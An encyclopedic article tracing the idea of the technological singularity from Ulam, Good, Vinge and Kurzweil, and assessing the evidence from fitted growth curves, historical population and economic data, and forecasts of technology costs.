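# The technological singularity and measured scientific progress

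## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by runaway technological growth. In most versions, this growth comes from artificial intelligence (AI). Once an AI can do the work of the people who design AI, it helps build a better one, and the process repeats. Proponents disagree about the date, the cause, and whether people would end up better off or extinct.

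Some authors model the technological singularity as a "finite-time singularity", the mathematical term for growth that passes every finite level before a fixed date, so that its graph climbs towards a vertical line. Others do not, and the idea of a technological singularity does not require anything to become infinite.

### From a remembered conversation to a date

The present use of "singularity" goes back to one sentence about the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technology, whose ever faster progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form we know. The wording is Ulam's, and he did not date the conversation, give an argument, or suggest that it touched on thinking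 machines. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it has no limit there, finite or infinite. Ulam may have meant the term only as a metaphor.

In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) described a crisis rather than a singularity. He thought technical progress had kept accelerating in an environment that had become too small and too poorly organised for it.

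I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced machines into the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, though philosophers still argue over whether that follows. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations sometimes omit this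 condition.

Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He did not say how fast the intelligence explosion would be. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how its successors would work because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected Ulam's word with Good's machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described four ways it could happen: computers that become superhumanly intelligent,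 large networks that "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge expected rapid change by analogy with the human advantage over animals. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection can work, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would outpace humans roughly as humans have outpaced animals. That would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had already felt this, because their extrapolations now hit "an opaque wall across the future". If the singularity failed to arrive, he wrote, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the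 design work behind it, and the world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever woke up.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicts that scientists will have reverse-engineered the human brain by 2029 (summarized in MIT Libraries, 2011). Machines with human-level intelligence would then have access to their own design, he says, and would improve it in faster and faster cycles. He predicts that in 2045 unenhanced people will no longer be able to follow technical progress.

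Kurzweil bases the later date, 2045, on a projection that the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, finds it unclear why any particular event should occur at that multiple, or why the developments Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already be transforming society. So 2045 is the year a projected curve reaches a very large multiple, and Kurzweil could have chosen a different multiple. He kept the date in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, whose publisher now describes the event as people connecting their brains directly to AI and raising their intelligence a millionfold.

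### Transhumanists and singularitarians

By 2005 the singularity already had a following, much of it among transhumanists. Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to exceed their biological limits by living far longer, thinking better, and perhaps one day moving their minds into computers. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in the 1950s. The Extropians, who gathered around Max More's Californian magazine *Extropy* from the late 1980s, turned the view into a movement and debated Vinge's idea at length during the 1990s. Kurzweil thanks More in the acknowledgments of *The Singularity Is Near* as an expert reader on philosophy and the acceleration of technology.

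Singularitarians are people who expect the singularity and want to help it go well. Kurzweil gave one chapter of his book the title "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Transhumanism and the belief that an intelligence explosion is coming do not entail each other. A transhumanist may expect enhancement to come slowly, through a series of drugs and implants, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion may dread it.

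### Three claims under one name

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people were using the word "singularity" for several claims that do not fit together well. The acceleration claim is that technology as a whole improves faster and faster. The unpredictability claim is that people today cannot foresee what happens after some point in the future. The explosion claim is that recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps improve the next, will quickly take machines far past human ability.

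Ulam's sentence combines acceleration with a point past which the familiar course of human affairs ends, but it does not mention an intelligence explosion. Vinge noticed this and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Good claimed there would be such an explosion, without relying on any historical trend, and added that the result would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Vinge held all three claims but considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

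Kurzweil bases his case on acceleration, specifically his "law of accelerating returns", the thesis that the rate of technological change itself grows exponentially. He also expects machines to redesign themselves, but he derives his dates from the trend. He holds the unpredictability claim only loosely. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see beyond, but he thinks people can reason about life after the singularity, just as physicists reason about black holes without having been inside one. His book is largely an attempt to reason about that life. Other writers merge the claims. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events.

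One of these claims could be true while another is false. Human engineers could improve chips, vaccines and batteries at a rising rate for a long time without any machine ever designing its successor. A single laboratory could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described even if most technologies stagnated for fifty years. The future can also be unpredictable without superhuman intelligence, since few people in 1900 could have described the world of 1950.

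In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and spoke of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. Taken at face value, this is an acceleration claim. Evidence that AI improves exponentially would support it, but would not show whether an explosion is coming.

Accounts of the singularity differ on who becomes superintelligent. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) distinguishes two scenarios. In the first, artificial minds surpass humanity, which writers often present as a threat. In the second, people merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves, which writers usually present as salvation. Good wrote about the first, Kurzweil writes mostly about the second, and Vinge allowed for both.

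### A quantity, its growth and a break

Amnon Eden and colleagues, who edited the 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, reduced these accounts to a common form, which the philosopher Thorstad adopts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In this form, a singularity hypothesis is a claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a break, or "discontinuity", in human history. Eden at first took superintelligence to be implied, but later listed it as a separate ingredient.

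Authors choose very different quantities. According to Eden, Good uses intelligence, Kurzweil uses computations per second for a fixed sum of money, several economists and philosophers use economic growth, and the physicist Eric Chaisson uses the flow of energy through a given mass of matter. Thorstad examines the general intelligence of artificial agents. Evidence about one of these quantities does not automatically apply to another. A century of cheaper computation counts as evidence about intelligence only if someone shows how much intelligence the extra computation adds. Vinge illustrated the difficulty by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight.

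Whether growth is "accelerating" depends on the measure. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, the percentage by which a quantity rises, from absolute growth, the amount added. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 adds more at each step, but its percentage rate stays at 100%. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in absolute terms.

Four curves come up again and again in this debate. Writing x for the quantity and dx/dt for the speed at which it rises:

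- Linear growth adds a fixed amount per year (dx/dt = c).
- Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage, so the doubling time never changes (dx/dt = rx).
- Logistic growth starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K (dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)).
- Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises with the quantity itself, so each doubling takes less time than the one before (dx/dt = kx²).

Every quantity in the table starts at 1 and reaches 2, to the nearest tenth, after two years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

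| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | no finite value |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | 24 | – |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | 91 | – |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of year 4. It passes 1,000 about a day and a half before the end. No real quantity doubles infinitely many times, so an equation of this kind must fail at some earlier date, and the practical question is how far the quantity has grown by then. With ordinary noisy data, nobody could tell the four curves apart in the first two years. The exponential and logistic curves are still close in year 4, although the logistic curve will never exceed 100.

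Exponential growth can be slower than people expect. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubles every two years, it needs twenty. According to Thorstad, this is why most authors give the intelligence explosion a faster curve, usually a hyperbolic one. In the model he cites from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work, machine intelligence takes 7.5 months to double. By month 17.9 it is a thousand times its starting level, and it becomes infinite at month 18. But a thousandfold rise in machine intelligence over twenty years would still be abrupt by the standards of most of history, so the example counts against exponential growth only for someone who already expects the explosion to take months.

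The growth also has to last. World population grew at an exponential or even hyperbolic pace for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. How long machine intelligence would have to keep growing depends on how far beyond the human level a writer has in mind. Thorstad quotes one pair of researchers who set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) above the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

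Even a sustained rise would not by itself establish the break. Eden reports that Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step must be more important than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. To make a full case for the singularity, one would have to measure a quantity that matters, show that its growth rate is rising or give a reason why it will, explain why nothing stops the growth for several orders of magnitude, and connect the level reached to a change in who or what directs human affairs. Most of the available evidence addresses only one of these four requirements.

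People who argue about the singularity draw on curves fitted to long-run history, data about technology and research productivity, philosophical arguments, and mathematical models of self-improving machines. They also use measurements of AI and the record of past forecasts. A smaller group of scholars studies belief in the singularity.

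## Curves fitted to long-run history

One way to argue for a singularity is to fit a curve to dates or quantities from as far back as records go, then extend it into the future. Authors have done this with computers, turning points in the history of life and technology, world population and the world economy. Many of the fits are close, but a close fit to past data does not necessarily make a curve a reliable forecast for the next few decades.

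### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explained his forecasts with two feedback loops. First, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the methods that create the next stage, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil thinks both loops have operated since life began, and that technology continues the process biological evolution started.

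In its strongest form, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns accounts for the limits of individual technologies. A method such as shrinking transistors follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, and eventually levels off. Engineers then switch to another method with its own S-curve, and the successive curves together continue the exponential growth. Kurzweil expected transistor shrinking to end by 2019 and computing to keep improving by other means, so showing that one technology has reached its limits does not refute him.

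Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, covering five technologies: mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more machines, and asked whether Lanier thought a device from about 1901 could match the price-performance of one from 2001. That is a good answer for this chart, since anyone can look up a machine's speed and price.

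Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He estimates that the whole twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, that the next 20 years' worth would take 14 years, and that the 20 after that would take seven. The historian Michael Bess argues in *Appendix L* of one of his books that this halving soon becomes absurd if taken literally, because infinitely many such intervals would fit in before 2030. But a rate that doubles every decade does not produce endless halving. Under that rule, each further 20 years' worth of progress takes about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and then 3.4 years. The sum of these intervals grows without limit as more are added, so Kurzweil's exponential law never reaches infinity.

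The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis raises a more serious objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He accepts that S-curves follow one another but argues that the whole chain traces a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and Italy's railways, which came in three. Kurzweil concedes that there is an ultimate ceiling but thinks it is too far off to matter before the singularity. The chart of 49 machines cannot settle this, because an S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost the same as an exponential. Modis calculates that the exponential runs 15 per cent above the S-curve only when the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. So even good data cannot rule out a ceiling some eight or ten times higher than the present level, or reveal one a million times higher.

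### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil relies on a different chart for the claim that change in general is accelerating. It plots major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The time between events falls from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the Web, and the points lie close to a straight line.

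Kurzweil anticipated the objection that he had picked the events to suit himself. He repeated the exercise with 15 lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and got the same line, though somewhat thicker because the lists disagreed over dates.

Modis compiled most of those lists, and he trusts them less than Kurzweil does. He writes in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that one list consisted of his own guesses, another had no dates until he added them, and a third came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. Kurzweil then added Modis's average of 13 of the lists as if it were one more independent source.

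Even 15 independent lists would share a bias towards the present, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Modis recalls being told he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and wonders whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook was. He suggests that fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern.

Modis merged 302 events from the lists into 28 "canonical milestones", each on average a little less than half as old as the one before. He puts the wheel and writing at 4,907 years before 2000, democracy at 2,437, the zero at 1,440, the printing press at 539 and the steam engine at 223. The rough halving goes back to the Big Bang. Anyone who names one great event for each halving of the time to the present will get a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever the true rate of change. If the halving continued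 forever, infinitely many milestones would also fall just before the day the author made the list. A scholar in 1500 who remembered his own century better than earlier ones would have found the acceleration converging on 1500.

Some of the acceleration is real. Stone tools changed very little over tens of thousands of years, while tools have changed a great deal in the past two centuries. But the chart mixes this real change of pace with an effect of memory, and we can't separate the two using the chart alone. Comparing lists that people drew up in 1800, 1900 and 2000 would help separate them.

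The logarithmic axes make the line look more reliable than it is, because a milestone with a date wrong by a factor of two moves only slightly. An axis of years before the present also cannot show the future, so extending the line to the corner of the chart brings it only to today. Modis objects that Kurzweil's other charts extend straight lines on logarithmic paper, even though Kurzweil criticises forecasters who do this on ordinary graph paper.

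Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, let the end point vary instead of fixing it at the present, and found that a simple hyperbola fits Kurzweil's milestones closely and reaches infinity around 2029. A list that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled without knowing of Kurzweil's gave 2027. The similar dates count against the idea that one author's taste produced the curve, though both authors look back on the past from the same period. Korotayev interprets the date as an inflection point rather than an explosion, and expects the pace of change to slow for a long time afterward.

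Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the amount of change each milestone brought, which he assumed was larger when the next milestone came sooner. If change grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, the waits between milestones shrink by a constant factor, and infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. His exponential fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within another year. The S-curve predicted the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

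The infinite change did not happen. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, a later update by Modis, reports that none of the milestones due by 2018 appeared. His own curve has not fully matched events either. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as the latest milestone, comparable to the internet and well ahead of 2033, and now puts the next one around 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still holds that the acceleration fits an S-curve and may soon slow. This is a weaker test than it appears because Modis decides what counts as a milestone.

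### How good a fit is, and where the ceiling lies

Kurzweil reports R² for his exponential fits as a measure of their quality. R² is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for. Modis objects that a steep line and an almost flat one correlate perfectly, even though one describes the other very poorly. His illustration is a little unfair, because the usual fitting procedure would never choose the flat line. The objection still holds, because when a quantity rises a thousandfold, nearly any rising curve accounts for nearly all of the variation. A gentle bend in the data barely lowers R², even though the forecast depends on that bend.

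Modis's example is American economic output, which Kurzweil plotted as a straight band on a logarithmic scale, with R² close to 1. Modis compared an exponential with an S-curve using chi-squared, which adds up the squared errors and is lower for a better fit. He got 3,250 for the exponential and 1,112 for the S-curve, and concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013.

Modis then tried to estimate how high the ceilings are. Kurzweil often says that a trend has reached the "knee" of its curve, where growth becomes explosive. An exponential has no such point, and the apparent bend moves with the vertical scale. Modis nevertheless asked where people would have placed the knee on curves that later levelled off. In 2006, using world population, American oil production and transistors per chip, he put it at between 3 and 28 per cent of the final ceiling. If Kurzweil is right that the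 knee of the overall trend is near, growth from there can be no more than about a hundredfold, even with a generous allowance for error. On Kurzweil's curve, a supercomputer of 2045 would perform 6 × 10²³ operations per second, so Modis put the final ceiling below 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil forecasts 10⁵⁰ and more.

Modis turns Kurzweil's rhetoric against him by calculating a ceiling from the knee of the curve, but the estimate is weak. Modis himself calls the knee subjective, so the ceiling is at least as uncertain. He also chose processes that had stopped growing or that he assumed would stop soon.

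World population shows how little S-curve fitting can be trusted over long periods. Modis fitted an S-curve to the twentieth century and got a ceiling of about 9 billion people. He fitted another to the years 0 to 2000, in steps of 50 years, and got a ceiling almost 200 times higher, 1.75 trillion by the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. The 50-year steps do not show the slowdown of the late twentieth century.

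Some of his S-curve forecasts have already failed. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to grow from 18 per cent of people to a ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years, with another wave of growth later. By 2022 about two-thirds of the world's population was online. He also inferred from the shortening intervals between versions of Windows that the technology was 70 to 80 per cent exhausted, but Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than any version he had plotted. Forecasters can predict levelling off too early as easily as they can explosive growth. Measuring how often such extrapolations fail would require data on many technologies, which the milestone charts do not contain.

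### Infinite population on a Friday

In November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday* in *Science*. They calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The date would also have been Heinz von Foerster's 115th birthday.

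The joke had a theory behind it. Write N for the number of people and a for the growth rate, so that dN/dt = aN. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and this gives an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues reasoned that creatures who can communicate also form coalitions against nature, so that a larger population copes better and a should rise with N. They set a proportional to N^(1/k), which leads to

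N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They then fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards. They obtained t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.99. The estimates lay about 7 per cent from the curve on average. With k so close to 1, this is almost exactly hyperbolic growth, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains.

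The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |

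In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. The world has a little over 8 billion.

Actual population exceeded the formula's forecast for more than thirty years, until the mid-1990s. In 2000, after four decades, the forecast was only about 12 per cent too high. But the population growth rate had peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. It fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s and is now about 1 per cent. Someone who compared only population totals would have noticed the failure about twenty years later than someone who compared growth rates.

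The theory was right about food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". But they wrongly assumed that people who could raise more children would do so. They thought only deliberate control of fertility could stop the growth, and proposed a "peoplo-stat" to cut the average family to slightly more than two children. The world average has since fallen to roughly that figure without worldwide control. Modis points out that only China, with about a fifth of humanity, imposed birth control nationwide by law. He attributes the decline to rising living standards, which gave people things they preferred to having more children.

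The blog essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) describes the failure as a broken loop. A larger population had produced more technology, which had fed more people. From the 1960s, extra wealth no longer increased the population at the old rate. No one could have foreseen this from two thousand years of data in which the loop had held. The date's small error margin, 5.5 years, applied only if the loop continued.

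Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that the fit had a good record. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This shows that the estimate was stable, but not that it was right. They knew that the formula had limits when run backwards, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

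### The world economy since the Stone Age

The economist Michael Kremer built an economic model of the same loop in 1993. If every person has some small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, then technology improves faster in a larger population. Before modern times, better technology mostly increased the number of people rather than their incomes, so the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. Kremer used population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found that it roughly did, until growth slowed in the late twentieth century. He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. When European ships reconnected them after 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had by far the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas,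 Australia and Tasmania in order of size. This evidence supports the link from population to ideas without relying on a fitted curve, but it doesn't show whether new ideas will keep increasing the population.

Economic output shows a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, using economist Bradford DeLong's figures, finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy. Alexander's essay *1960* describes a graph on which the economy's doubling time falls in a nearly straight line towards zero in the early twenty-first century. He writes that an ancient Egyptian using the same methods could have predicted the date of infinite growth to within a century or two.

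The American economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve to much the same history. Hanson (2000) modeled two million years of estimated world output as a sequence of exponential growth modes. He wanted to know whether very long-run data could justify the high share prices of the time, and in particular how likely the economy was to change its mode of growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting era, about every 900 years in the farming era, and within 15 years or less in the industrial era. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson suggested that another such jump, if it comes, might come within a century and bring doubling times measured in days.

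Hanson's curve has steps but no finite-time singularity. It rests on three growth modes with only two transitions between them, which is very little evidence about a third transition, and Hanson called the suggestion weak. The curve is also a sum of exponentials, in which every term is present from the start. Taken literally, it implies that a tiny industrial economy was already growing among the first toolmakers.

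David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to continuous acceleration and added random shocks. Roodman (2026), first circulated in 2020, models gross world product with a stochastic differential equation, in which each shock pushes output off its path and alters all later growth. This is more realistic than scattering independent errors around a smooth curve, because a plague or a war has lasting effects. In the model fitted to the historical record, an explosion of output is all but inevitable, with a median date of 2047.

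The important number is an exponent, B. Suppose that the growth rate g rises with output Y as g = sY^B, where s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, which is Kremer's case and very nearly that of the 1960 population formula. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, and stressed in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that any value above 0 leads to infinity in finite time. Leaving out the shocks, the time remaining is

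1 / (B × g)

With world growth at 3 per cent, the time to infinity is 33 years if B is 1, 61 years if B is 0.55, and 333 years if B is 0.1. The date therefore depends heavily on an exponent that nobody can measure well. To reach infinity in 2047, 27 years after 2020, with B at 0.55, the economy should already have been growing at 6 to 7 per cent a year in 2020, about twice its actual rate. The fitted curve overpredicts growth for an economy of today's size, much as the population formula did from the mid-1970s.

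Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He draws two lessons from the conflict between the fit and common sense. The first is that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. The second is that the world system may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, in which case it could also collapse.

All of these fits depend on estimates for periods when nobody collected the data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the Neolithic Revolution, when farming began, to the twentieth century. His main criticism is that the population figures for most of that period are little better than guesses, so a regression on them partly reflects the assumptions behind those guesses. He found little support for steady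 acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, and thought that a long period of slow growth followed by a sharp change fitted the data at least as well.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel switched between two targets. Evidence that B is not 1 would refute Kremer's version, but a singularity needs only a B above 0. Roodman is right about this, but the ancient data are too poor to rule out a B of 0 between one revolution and the next. Holden Karnofsky, who has relied on the accelerating picture in his own writing, calls it a reasonable but ambiguous fit in *A note on historical economic growth* and says that he is far from confident. Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that growth is much faster now than it was in 1500, but they disagree about whether it accelerated continuously or in separate jumps. If acceleration was continuous, the past sixty years are an exception to the normal pattern,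 whereas a history of separate jumps gives no basis for a forecast until someone identifies the next one.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used modern economic statistics instead of ancient data, and asked what they would look like if computing were already moving the economy towards a singularity. In his model, whether the economy approaches a singularity depends on how readily firms replace workers with machines as machines get cheaper. If they do so readily enough, capital takes a growing share of income, the capital stock grows faster than output, and productivity accelerates. If they do not, labour remains the bottleneck and even very cheap computing adds less and less to output.

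Nordhaus looked for these signs mainly in American data since the Second World War, and most of the tests were negative. Productivity growth, the most direct sign, had slowed. The share of income going to capital and the share of computers and software within capital had moved in the right direction, but so slowly that a singularity would be on the order of a century away. His data end before the present generation of AI systems, so newer data could change the result. The tests are easy to repeat because they use published national accounts. They measure the steps in the feedback loop instead of the growth curve it once produced.

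The long-run record gives good reason to doubt that growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is a law of nature, since growth was far slower for most of history. It also includes one well-documented hyperbolic trend that broke because just one of those links failed. Alexander suggests that AI could repair that link by turning money into researchers without first turning it into people. That depends on how much progress an additional researcher, human or artificial, produces, which data on ancient populations cannot show.

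## Measured trends in technology and in research productivity

Companies and governments have recorded prices, production and research spending for much of the past century, and these records are far more reliable than any estimate of ancient output. Researchers have used them to measure how well past trends predicted later progress, how often a technology jumped ahead of its trend, and how much research each advance required.

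### Forecasting costs from past costs

Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = A × e^(−mt)

Here t is the time in years, A is the starting cost and m is the rate of improvement. Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls with the number that manufacturers have already built. If x is cumulative production, then

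cost = B × x^(−w)

and each doubling of x lowers the cost by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20, a tenfold fall in cost takes a little more than ten doublings, by which time manufacturers have built about 1,300 times as many units as at the start. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing.

The difference between the laws matters for the singularity because Wright's law leaves room for a feedback loop. Under Wright's law, faster production also speeds up progress, whereas under Moore's law, costs depend only on time.

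Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four variants on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used a method called hindcasting. For each year in a series, they fitted each law to the earlier data only, forecast the cost in every later year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

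Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that the square root of this error typically grew by about 0.025 a year. The expected error grew quickly in their forecast for home solar power, which used data up to 2009. They expected a kilowatt-hour to cost six cents in 2020, with a typical miss of a factor of two in either direction, and two cents in 2030, with a typical miss of a factor of five or more.

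Nordhaus had proposed one of the six laws, which combined time with cumulative production. This law fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Most of the long-run curves in the debate about the singularity have been tested only on how well they fit past data.

Wright's and Moore's laws perform so similarly because production itself has grown exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth, the cost falls by about 7 per cent a year, and both laws describe the decline equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms this with more forecasts. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount. Because time and production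 have nearly always risen together, the record can't show what would happen if production or research suddenly grew much faster.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of such a forecast should be. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that cost changes each year by an average percentage plus a random shock with a permanent effect. From 66 technologies, they kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. They then made 6,391 simulated forecasts, each using only six years of prices, for up to 20 years ahead.

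For a forecast τ years ahead from m past yearly changes, the simplest version of their model has a squared error that grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated random shocks, and the second from error in estimating the average trend, which more data can reduce. With m = 5, the sum is 1.2 for one year and 100 for 20 years, so the typical error in the logarithm is about nine times larger at 20 years. Error in estimating the trend then accounts for four-fifths of the squared error. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts because good years tend to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model matched the errors well at nearly every range.

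In 2013 dollars, solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would keep falling by roughly 10 per cent a year, and put the probability that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent. Their formula implies a median of 15 cents for 2030 and a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to $1.20. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling modules for around ten cents a watt, well below the median forecast for that year but inside the 95 per cent range.

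The table converts some of their estimated rates into percentages.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | −8% | 9 years |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | −3% | 23 years |
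| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |

Computers have improved unusually fast compared with the other technologies here, but an exponential describes the others reasonably well too, including milk production. An exponential trend is therefore weak evidence that a technology is heading for a singularity.

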